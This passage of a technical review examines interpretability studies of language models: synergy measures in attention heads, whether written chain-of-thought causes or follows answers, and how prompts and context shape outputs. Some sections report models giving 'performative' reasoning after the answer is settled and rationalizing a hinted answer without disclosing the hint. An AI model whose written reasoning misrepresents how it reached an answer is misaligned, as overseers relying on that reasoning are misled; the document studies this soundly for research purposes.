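Φ is unsuitable for finding out where a model computed a result. It is zero for any strictly *feedforward* system, meaning one in which no part can influence itself through a loop. A forward pass has no loops, because results move only up through the layers or across to later positions, so its Φ is zero whether many computations share an internal result or none do. Over a whole response, upper layers can influence lower ones only through the written tokens, so any Φ above zero would depend on the text.

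Second, IIT assigns Φ to physical substrates, such as neurons or transistors, not to the software they run. The same model could have a different Φ on different hardware, even if its activations and output were identical.

The best-known objection to IIT uses the first feature. In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig and colleagues note that a network with loops, run for a limited number of steps, can be replaced by a feedforward network that gives the same output for every input. The replacement contains a copy of the original network for each step. IIT may assign a high Φ to the original, but it must assign zero to the feedforward version. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects say and do, which is the same for both networks. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or impossible to test.

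Defenders of IIT reply that experiments on behaviour are not the only evidence. On their view, we know from our own case that experience exists and what it is like, and we can use this knowledge to draw conclusions about physical structure. The theory then predicts that two systems can behave alike and differ in consciousness. Another reply is that the unfolded network usually needs far more units, so a brain of limited size could not simply replace its recurrent network with an unfolded one. Kleiner and Hoel argue in *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021) that the difficulty also affects any other theory whose predictions about a subject's experience can change while the subject's reports stay the same.

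Both sides of the debate about consciousness accept that Φ can differ between systems with identical outputs. Φ depends on how a system is built, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular result was in the text.

Calculating Φ for a large network is also impractical, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of units, as *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) notes. That paper replaces Φ with a cheaper quantity called intrinsic information. It calculates this for each output token and rewards the model for it during training, while stating that a high value would not mean the model is conscious. *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) gives a practical estimate by Mediano and colleagues, which compares a system $S$ with its two halves $M^1$ and $M^2$:

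$$\hat\varphi = I(S_{t-\tau};S_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{2} I(M^k_{t-\tau};M^k_t).$$

This estimate is based on observed statistics, not on the physical machine. It can also be negative. If two components hold the same random bit and keep it, the whole carries 1 bit about its future and each half carries 1 bit about its own, so the estimate is $1 - 2 = -1$. Estimates like these are closer to ΦID than to the Φ of the theory, and they depend in the same way on what counts as a time step.

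### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied ΦID to open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. They gave the models six kinds of prompt, from correcting a sentence to writing a dialogue, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. At every generated token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector, which is $\sqrt{o_1^2 + \dots + o_d^2}$ for an output $o = (o_1, \dots, o_d)$.

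DeepSeek V2 Lite sends each token through only some of its many feed-forward blocks, called *experts*. For this model, the researchers used experts instead of heads.

This gave them a series of 100 numbers for each head and prompt. For every pair of heads, they calculated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, then averaged each over prompts and over each head's partners. They ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted one rank from the other. In all the model families, the most synergistic heads or experts were mostly in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. The researchers call the middle region a *synergistic core* and compare it with a similar pattern that an earlier study found in the human brain.

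Because the score is a difference between ranks, some layers always rank as the most synergistic, even if all heads have nearly the same synergy. The score also doesn't measure what the heads represent. Two heads whose output vectors point in different directions, one representing "spider" and the other "ant", get the same number if the vectors are equally long.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) provides some outside evidence about early layers. In the early layers of models including GPT-2 and BERT, every group of three heads it evaluated was redundant. This fits the redundant periphery but doesn't test the synergistic core. The paper's score for pairs of heads can't show whether a pair is synergistic or redundant, because under the paper's approximation the score equals mutual information.

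Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed Pythia-1B through training to find out whether the architecture alone produces the core. The pattern was absent at the earliest checkpoints and formed gradually, so learning is necessary for it. But an untrained model also writes nearly random text, so the series at the start and end of training came from very different texts. Running every checkpoint on the same text would show whether the change is in the network or in what it writes.

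### Removing and training the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also removed heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with five random orders. They measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved away from those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{intact}}(x)\,\log \frac{p_{\text{intact}}(x)}{p_{\text{ablated}}(x)},$$

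averaged over the response. Removing synergistic heads changed the predictions more than removing random ones, in all four models they tested. For this comparison they gave the ablated model the text that the intact model had written. The difference therefore arises within the forward passes and can't come from the two models writing different words.

In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of 25% of the heads and had the model solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic heads and least when it affected the most redundant ones.

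These results are good evidence that the score finds important heads, but weaker evidence that the heads matter because of synergy, since the selected heads are mostly in the middle layers and the random ones are spread over the whole network. It would help to compare the selected heads with random heads from the same layers, as Dutta and colleagues did in their steering experiments.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further, updating only half of its heads each time: the more synergistic half, the more redundant half or a random half. They used both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and training favours the successful ones.

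With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of which heads to train made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the best accuracy on MATH over five runs each, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half. Runs of the same kind may differ very little, so five standard deviations need not be a large gain in accuracy. The researchers also reported the best of several checkpoints from each run, which raises every score somewhat.

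Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take the difference between the two methods as a sign that synergy supports generalisation rather than memorisation. They tested this on one small model and one subject, so it remains a hypothesis.

They name several limits. They did not analyse the MLPs of the ordinary transformers, they summarised each head's output by its length, which is crude, they tested fine-tuning but not training from scratch, and they used their own short list of prompts. The choice of time step is the limit that matters most for separating internal from scaffolded structure, but they do not include it. They do note that a transformer allows several notions of time, and that they chose one generated token.

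### How a written token can produce persistent synergy

A result can pass from one generation step to the next either internally through the cache or externally through the written token. ΦID measures only whether the activations at the two steps depend on each other, and either route can create that dependence.

An invented example, which is not a claim about any real model, illustrates this. Suppose two heads hold independent random bits, $a$ and $b$. The model writes one of four tokens, which together encode two bits: $a \oplus b$ (the XOR of the two) and a fresh random bit $r$ from the sampling. At the next step, neither head uses the cache. They read only the new token, and their values become

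$$\text{head 1} = r, \qquad \text{head 2} = r \oplus a \oplus b .$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ alone gives any information about the two values at the next step. Even together they don't predict either later value on its own, because $r$ is random. But they determine the XOR of the later values, which is $r \oplus r \oplus a \oplus b = a \oplus b$. The total information from one step to the next is therefore 1 bit, and at each step only the pair carries it, so persistent synergy is 1 bit. This time the synergy isn't an artifact of MMI, because every mutual information that involves a single head on either side is zero, which leaves nothing to count as redundant or unique.

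The text alone connected the two steps, so anyone could have read the token and replaced it. If the token instead encodes only $r$ and the heads obtain $a \oplus b$ from the cache, the link is internal. The two heads still have the same values as before, and persistent synergy is again 1 bit.

Real models can use both routes at once, and these scores don't show how much each contributes to the synergistic core. The ablation results show that the selected heads affect the next prediction when the text is fixed, but those heads were chosen using synergy scores measured while each model generated its own text, so the ablations don't settle the question.

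The same problem affects a prediction that Riedl and Rosas have not yet tested. They conjecture that written reasoning moves synergy out of the network and into the text, so a model trained to reason in writing should need less synergy within each pass. Measuring synergy from one generated token to the next would be a poor test of this, because it would also count synergy that went through the text.

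### Controls that would separate the routes

One control replaces the token the model wrote with one from an unrelated run before the next pass begins, and leaves the cache unchanged. The synergy disappears if the model's own token carried the link, but it can survive if the cache did.

A second control is a *matched shuffle*, which pairs head 1 from one response with head 2 from another. This keeps each head's own pattern over time but destroys any connection between the two heads. Within a single long response, a researcher can instead cut one head's series into blocks and rearrange them. Riedl and Rosas say that ΦID over time requires such comparisons. Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic-core study.

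The table shows what the two controls would give in the three invented cases, with persistent synergy in bits under MMI.

| Case | Original | After matched shuffle | After replacing the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head keeps its own bit through the cache | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The written token links the heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The cache links the heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Identifying the third case requires both controls. The shuffle detects synergy that doesn't depend on any link between the heads, but it can't show which route a real link takes. Replacing the token tests the route, but without the shuffle, the first case would still look like internal integration.

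Replacing tokens in a real model also creates odd text, which may disturb the activations. A milder version feeds every model the same text, written by someone else, so the model's own choices can't affect the next step. But the text is still a common cause of the activations. Its successive words depend on one another, so heads that respond only to the current word would still show dependence over time.

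The most direct change would be to use layers as the time axis. For example, the sources could be activations at layer 20 and the targets activations at layer 21 for the same token position, sampled across many different texts. The model generates no text between those layers, so a new token can't link them. The existing text could still explain the result, because the residual stream carries information about the input through every layer. The study would also need a text baseline or an intervention to address this.

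Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report none of these controls for their synergy scores.

### The axis and sources in two other studies

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, use nearly the same method, again with the lengths of head outputs as sources and one generated token as the time step. They analysed responses, mainly from Qwen3-8B, to ten GSM8K questions, and used MMI. The most synergistic heads were again in the interior of the network, and removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. They do not mention a shuffled comparison when describing the estimation.

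They also scored whole layers, comparing the layers as components and still treating successive tokens as time steps. When they used only the MLP part of each layer, synergy rose gradually towards the later intermediate layers. Adding attention made the middle region more pronounced. The location of the core therefore depends partly on which components one measures.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't use ΦID but is more informative about internal structure. They gave the model word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat", which follows the rule ABBA. They trained a probe to recognise the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on patterns with entirely different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probe transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to read. The model generates no text between input and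 measurement, and counting words could not solve the task because the two sets share no words. The result suggests that middle layers represent a relation the text never names, although a probe can't show that the model uses it.

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies PID to written reasoning. The sources are a reasoning step and the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. Each text is converted into a vector by a separate, small language model, so the method uses no activations from the model that did the reasoning. If one step calculates $3x$, the next calculates $2y$, and the answer is $3x + 2y$, the two steps are synergistic. This analysis describes how the scaffold is organised, but it can't show whether the model relied on the scaffold.

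They designed their method to find repetition, and it does so with moderate success. It identified redundant steps in an annotated set with 61.9% accuracy, about 10 percentage points better than comparing the steps by similarity.

### Estimating synergy from limited data

Even with the right axis, synergy is hard to estimate because it is calculated by subtracting several estimated quantities, whose errors add up. Estimates of mutual information from small samples also tend to be too high, and the excess is larger for combinations of variables than for single ones.

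For two independent variables with $m$ and $n$ possible values and $N$ samples, the usual estimate of mutual information exceeds the true value of zero by about $(m-1)(n-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits. A response of 100 tokens gives 99 pairs of successive steps. If every head has only two possible values, the excess is about 0.007 bits from one head to another. For a pair of heads it is about 0.066 bits, nine times as much, because a pair has four possible states. Much of that difference is counted as synergy, and finer measurements increase the error.

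Halder and colleagues sort the text vectors into clusters before estimating anything, and the number of clusters affects the result. For one step of a running-distance problem, with the same text and model, the estimated synergy was 0.12 bits with 10 clusters, 0.22 with 15 and 0.34 with 20. The order of the four parts was more stable than their size, so comparisons within one setting are safer than absolute values. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates depend on such choices.

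Studies that assume a normal distribution don't use clusters, but their results depend on that assumption being true. They also treat the tokens of a response as samples from one unchanging process, which is a poor description of a response that begins with a calculation and ends with a summary.

All the ΦID scores come from pairs of heads, so a result that depends on several heads at once may not appear in them. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full decomposition becomes intractable for six or more sources.

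### Synergy measured by intervention

The clearest way to avoid the problem of the written token is to measure synergy by changing components within a single pass. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does something close to this with ten attention heads in GPT-2, using the John and Mary task, where the model has to name the person who receives the milk. The experiment covers all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of the heads on five sets of prompts, and divides the heads' effects into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. It measures only the prediction of one next token, so newly written text cannot link the heads.

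Synergy was strongest between *induction heads*, which detect earlier occurrences of a pattern, and *S-inhibition heads*, which suppress the name that occurs twice. Their average synergy was 0.383, compared with a redundancy of 0.003. Three other heads had almost no effect when patched one at a time but contributed clearly in pairs, so the usual method of patching single heads would have missed them.

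This shows that components can depend on each other within one pass. It is less clear that they share a result that isn't written in the prompt. The heads select the answer, "Mary", from the prompt, but the model has to derive the fact that John is the name that occurs twice. To show internal coordination, an experimenter would have to replace that derived fact and check that several of the heads change their behaviour accordingly. A synergy score alone does not test this.

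## Does written reasoning produce the answer or follow it?

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the question can influence the answer by two routes. Attention at the answer position can read the activations at the question's own words, where the model may already have worked out part or all of the answer, or it can read the written reasoning. If the first route determines the answer, the reasoning follows a result the model already had, however convincing the steps look. If the second route does, the model is using its own text as a scaffold.

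### Changing each route separately

Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It writes "The animal is a spider" and then gives the number. An experimenter can replace "spider" with "ant" in the written sentence. Independently, the experimenter can change the activations at the question's positions without changing any words, by overwriting the keys and values there with those from a question of the same length about the animal that builds anthills.

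The table gives results for two imaginary models. Each score is the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6", so the model answers 8 when the score is positive.

| Written word | Question activations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | webs | 5 | 5 |
| ant | webs | −3 | 4 |
| spider | anthills | 3 | 4 |
| ant | anthills | −5 | −5 |

Model A relies mostly on its written sentence. Changing a word in that sentence lowers its score by 8, and changing the question's activations lowers it by 2. Model B can get the answer either from its written sentence or directly from the question, so either change alone lowers its score by only 1, but both together lower it by 10. An experimenter who only edited the text would wrongly conclude that model B ignores its reasoning.

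When an experimenter changes a written word, the model recomputes the activations at its position. These activations also depend on the question, so they can carry information from it that a reader of the transcript cannot see. For example, if the experimenter swaps the question's activations and the model then reprocesses the sentence, the activation at the word "spider" may come to represent an ant. Holding the sentence's activations at their original values prevents this.

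Suppose model A's score falls from 5 to 3 with reprocessing, but only to 4.5 without it. Of the 2 points that the question's activations contribute, 0.5 reach the answer directly. The other 1.5 pass through activations at the positions of the written words, not through the words themselves. In the patching studies of GSM8K solutions described earlier, activations at reasoning tokens seemed to hold more than the written steps did, which gives some reason to expect such a path.

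### What the usual tests mix together

The simplest test stops the reasoning partway, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and records what the model outputs. If the model already gives the same answer as it does after its full reasoning, it did not need the remaining text to reach it. But Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the phrase itself pushes the model to commit when it might have continued deliberating. Cutting the text, like any deletion, also removes both its content and the positions where the model could compute. And if the model has already written down the result, the forced answer may be a copy of it.

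Editing a step keeps the reasoning about the same length, but the experimenter must decide what to do with the steps after it. If they are kept, they may repeat the original result and hide the effect of the edit. If the model rewrites them, it may correct the error, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean it ignored the edited step. Deleting them combines the edit with a truncation.

Blocking attention leaves the words in place and stops the answer position from reading them. The software excludes a set of positions $B$ from the softmax, so the weight $a_j$ on every other position grows:

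$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1-\sum_{i \in B} a_i}.$$

If an attention head put 60% of its weight on the reasoning and 30% on the question, blocking the reasoning raises the question's share to 75%. This strengthens the direct path from the question to the answer while cutting the path through the written reasoning. Blocking also removes the words along with any unwritten information at those positions, so it cannot separate their effects. Tokens between the reasoning and the answer may already contain the result, in which case the block has to cover them too.

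Patching activations while keeping the text the same can separate the effect of the words from the effect of anything else the activations carry. But like the steering method of Dutta and colleagues, the patch may work by changing what the model writes next, so the rest of the text has to stay fixed too.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used truncation to find the point in a chain of thought where the answer settles. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded $p_i$, the model's confidence in its most probable answer after $i$ sentences. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

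$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

If confidence starts at 0.20 and goes to 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95 over four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence within a chain of reasoning was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Every chain has a largest increase, so the finding is how much it exceeded the others. In every response evaluated, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with the full reasoning.

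The amount of reasoning after the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they don't change the probability of the final answer.

The text before the boundary seems to affect the answer. In many chains, when forced to answer partway through, the model at some point gave a confident answer that differed from its final one. These chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. The researchers also excluded every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so in the remaining responses the model needed something that came with the written text, though this may have been the extra token positions rather than the words.

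A sharp rise in confidence doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer internally or relied on its written reasoning. Confidence would also jump after a sentence that states the result for the first time, because the model then only has to copy it. The boundary may therefore mark the point where the scaffold was complete, and an answer unaffected by any later step can still depend entirely on earlier ones.

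The researchers tested the two sides of the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. They either altered numbers after the boundary and kept the whole chain, or altered numbers up to the boundary and deleted the rest. With 20% of the numbers altered, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the errors were after the boundary and in 61% when they were before it. With 50% altered, the figures were 72% and 27%. Text before the boundary clearly matters more. But errors in the text after it, which supposedly has no effect on the answer, still changed 28% of answers at the higher rate, perhaps because that text restates the result and the model copies the altered version.

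### How well probes find the boundary

Finding the boundary by truncation requires forcing an answer at each sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to find it during generation. Each probe combines the activations at the ends of the most recent sentences and classifies the current state as no guess, a temporary guess or the final guess. They counted a detection when the probe gave "final guess" for two sentences in a row, at the boundary or after it. The table shows results for MATH-500, the mathematics dataset that also supplied the training examples.

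| Model | Detected | Too early | Exactly at boundary | Median delay (share of chain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 4% | 19% |

The probes usually detected that the answer had settled, but often well after it happened. They also worked on other mathematics, logic and science questions, with detection rates from 69% to 99%. This makes it less likely that they had only learned features of one dataset.

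Scalena and colleagues also compared their probes with a rule that stops every chain at a fixed fraction of its length. The probes did better, which shows that they respond to the individual chain. But there was no text baseline, so they could be responding to phrases such as "so the answer must be".

### Easy questions and hard ones

On easy questions, the answer can often be decoded almost from the start of the chain of thought. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a partial chain of thought: training a probe that pools activations from all tokens so far, forcing the model to answer early, and asking another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text had committed to an answer. It tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B.

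On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, probes and forced answers were accurate early, and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

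In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option more than 90% probability from the first step, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text *performative* because it reads like deliberation even though the answer is already decodable.

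The monitor had instructions to output "N/A" if the partial reasoning did not settle the answer, so that it would not solve the question from its own knowledge. Otherwise, it might have predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy questions from the question alone. The gap between probe and monitor is therefore not a test against a text baseline, but it does show that the model had not yet written its answer, and so that the reasoning text lagged behind. Forced answering supports this more directly, because the model itself could already give the answer.

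Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In the smallest model that Boppana and colleagues tested on MMLU-Redux, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty of the task. They excluded questions that a model could answer immediately, which may explain part of this disagreement, because Boppana and colleagues saw the most performative text on such questions.

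### The final answer or the next word?

A probe that predicts a model's final answer may be detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate, before it had named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate that came next and another to predict the final answer.

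For Qwen3.5-4B, the next candidate could be decoded with 96.6% accuracy (chance was 23.4%) and the final answer with 22.1% accuracy (chance was 18.6%). In the model's concluding text, accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and 85.7% one token before. High accuracy near the end of a chain may therefore reflect the word the model is about to write and be weak evidence of when the answer settled.

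The researchers also patched activations within a single response. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, they replaced the activation at layer 20 with one from just before it mentioned another. The model mentioned that other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no patch. This suggests that the state that selects the next candidate to mention is largely separate from whatever determines the final answer. Han and colleagues treat the result as exploratory and point out that an activation just before a word must contain what the model needs to produce that word. The earlier text also stayed in place, so the model could still use it to reach the original answer.

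The pattern reversed with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where a probe that could draw on all the text so far predicted the final answer with accuracy 63 percentage points above the baseline of always choosing the most common letter, compared with 23 points for the next option mentioned. The advantage for the final answer was 40 points even before the model had referred to any option by letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not simply solving the questions.

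The early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions therefore probably don't reflect only the words the model was about to write. But the model, task, probe and measured positions all differed between the two settings, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference caused the reversal. An attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes did not train properly.

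### Reasoning towards a suggested answer

If a prompt suggests an answer, a model may adopt it and then write an argument that never mentions the suggestion. Mirtaheri and Belkin call this *motivated reasoning* in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026). They gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert had chosen option A. A response counted as *motivated* if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, *aligned* if it chose that option either way, and *resistant* if it kept a different answer despite the hint. They then used a keyword filter to remove responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

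Probes on activations from before the reasoning began distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65–0.82. When separating only motivated from aligned responses, these probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

A related probe predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU with the expert hint, its accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell towards the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. For the Qwen and Gemma models, accuracy at the end was high even when the model did not follow the hint, so the probe was not just detecting the chosen answer. The activations at the last reasoning token carried information that was missing from the written reasoning. But the prompt still contained that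 information, and attention could retrieve it at any time. The dip in the middle may mean only that the information was not needed at those positions.

GPT-5-nano is a weak text baseline because, unlike the probes, it received no labelled examples. Telling motivated from aligned responses means predicting what the model would have answered without the hint. The question's difficulty helps predict that answer, and a text classifier trained on the same examples could use it too.

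Motivated reasoning may produce the answer rather than follow it. A hint may push the model towards arguments for option A, and those arguments may then lead it to answer A. The reasoning would be biased, but the hint would still have worked through it. One way to check would be to place the reasoning from the hinted run after the question without the hint. If the model still chooses A, the text alone was enough to produce the effect. If it returns to its original answer, the choice of A depended on having the hint in the prompt.

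Results on tool use also leave open whether early activations affect a model's decision directly or through the written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision. This is good evidence that the early activations influence what the model does, but it doesn't show that they bypass the text, because the push also changed the reasoning, which may in turn have changed the decision. Repeating the push with the original reasoning held fixed would test whether the activations can change the decision directly.

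### Does reliance on the text fade?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much each written step contributes. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's margin $D$ for the correct answer, which is its logit minus that of the best alternative:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

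If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. If it rises from 8 to 12, the score is −50, meaning the error made the model more confident in the correct answer. The researchers divide both margins by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but that constant cancels in the ratio.

| Model | PrOntoQA (logic) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
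| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models depended heavily on the steps for arithmetic. On the logic problems their dependence varied widely, although each was right at least 99% of the time with clean reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude from the negative score that Gemma had already computed its answer and that the written reasoning distracted it. The edits could also explain the score. Deleting the later steps may itself have raised the margin. One of their example edits also changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative word might favour the answer "False" regardless of the argument. Separate scores for true and false answers would help check this.

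The *reasoning horizon* is the step, excluding the first, at which an error does the most damage on average. Ye and colleagues place it at 70–85% of the chain and say that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their results vary more than this range suggests. The horizon was step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, but in logic it was the last of 16 steps for both DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, so there were no later steps for the models to rely on less.

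They also acknowledge that a low score can occur either because the model does not use the step or because the earlier steps are already enough. The written reasoning is irrelevant only in the first case. In the second, the model may still rely completely on the reasoning in those earlier steps.

### Written steps when unspoken results are missing

Another approach is to damage the model's ability to hold unspoken results and see whether written steps compensate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with the *J-lens*, a method that finds, for each vocabulary token, the activation direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. Sparse combinations of these directions make up the *J-space*. The researchers removed the ten most active directions at every token position in a band of layers, but spared those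 for tokens among the ten most probable outputs of an undamaged pass, to avoid removing words the model was about to write.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this intervention barely affected MMLU multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification, but the strongest version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero. On GSM8K, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model that writes down intermediate results no longer has to hold them in the J-space. If so, the written steps act as a scaffold that supports the answer when the model's unwritten reasoning is damaged.

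However, the rule that spared probable outputs may also have contributed. If a problem requires multiplying 3 by 4 and then adding 5, a model that answers directly has to compute 12 without writing it. Since 12 is probably not among its likely next outputs, the ablation can remove it. A model that writes its steps is about to output "12" when it computes that number, so the rule protects the 12. The two conditions would then differ in how much the ablation removed as well as in whether the model wrote its steps. Each written step is also easier to compute than the whole problem, so it may tolerate more damage.

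Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, one could put the intermediate results into the prompt and ask only for the final number. The model would then have the written results without having produced them under the rule's protection. If accuracy survived the ablation, the text itself would explain it. A second test could spare the direction for "12" in the direct condition. Accuracy should recover if removing that number was the main cause of failure.

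### What reasoning can do after the answer is decodable

An answer that is decodable early may still be wrong, and later reasoning can correct it. In another example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's top prediction was at first the option that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence in that option reached 90% after the model had discussed each option. Stopping the model there would have kept the error, because at step 38 the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

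High agreement between early and final answers can hide corrections made by later reasoning. Suppose a probe's early output matches the final answer on 90 of 100 questions. On the other ten, later reasoning corrects eight errors, introduces one and replaces one wrong answer with another. Accuracy rises by seven percentage points despite the 90% agreement.

The general pattern in Boppana and colleagues' data also suggests that expressions of doubt are at least partly genuine. They asked the text monitor to mark steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 4.5% of steps in other responses. The timing was less clear. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's output, while GPT-OSS's marked steps tended to precede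 them. The results also depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

Reasoning can also raise confidence without changing the most probable answer. If the probability of that answer rises from 0.70 to 0.95, a test that always takes the most probable token will show no difference, but sampling will give a different answer 5% of the time instead of 30%.

Much of the later text does seem dispensable on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95% confidence, they kept 97% of its performance and saved 68% of the tokens. But a check changes the answer only when it finds an error, so removing the checks would make no difference in most runs. Testing whether the later steps can correct mistakes requires planting a wrong result just before the answer settles and letting the model continue. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before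 that point but deleted the reasoning after it, so the model had no chance to correct the error.

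## Can coherence supplied by prompts, tools and other model instances be traced?

Both a model's own reasoning and text from other sources can organise its output. A user may put facts, examples or instructions in the prompt, a calculator may return a number, and another copy of the model may affect what it reads next. All of this enters as tokens, so it is easy to see what the model received. It is harder to tell how much of the answer came from that text and how much the network would have produced without it.

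### A fact in the prompt against a fact in the weights

If a passage says Paris is the capital of France and the model answers "France", the model may have read the answer or recalled it. Researchers often separate the two by making the passage false. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) describes prompts that state "Paris is the capital of Italy" and then repeat "Paris is the capital of" for the model to complete. "Italy" counts as an answer from the context, "France" as one from stored knowledge, and anything else as undefined.

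Models mostly follow the text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models gave the answer stated in the context 94–100% of the time when it contradicted what they had learned. The Paris prompt makes this especially easy because it repeats a phrase, so a model can copy whatever followed that phrase the first time. The answer "Italy" is then certainly scaffolded, but it doesn't show that the model took the sentence as information about Paris.

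Deleting a passage is a poor test of whether it supplied the content of an answer, because an irrelevant passage can also change the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites experiments in which researchers put an irrelevant passage, such as one about medieval poetry, before a question such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. In over 60% of cases, the six models tested changed an answer they had given without the passage. This is another reason to replace a scaffold with text of equal length instead of deleting it.

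An experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and block attention from the answer position to the passage. If the answer changes from "Italy" to "France", the model had the stored fact available but was answering from the passage. A narrower version disables single attention heads, which earlier work had sorted into "context heads" and "memory heads". These labels don't seem to be stable. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) set heads to zero in two types of conflict, one created by substituting a word and the other by adding a coherent false context. Half of the most influential context heads in the first type had the opposite effect in the second. A list of heads from one experiment therefore can't reliably trace the source of an answer in another.

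### Probes for the source of an answer

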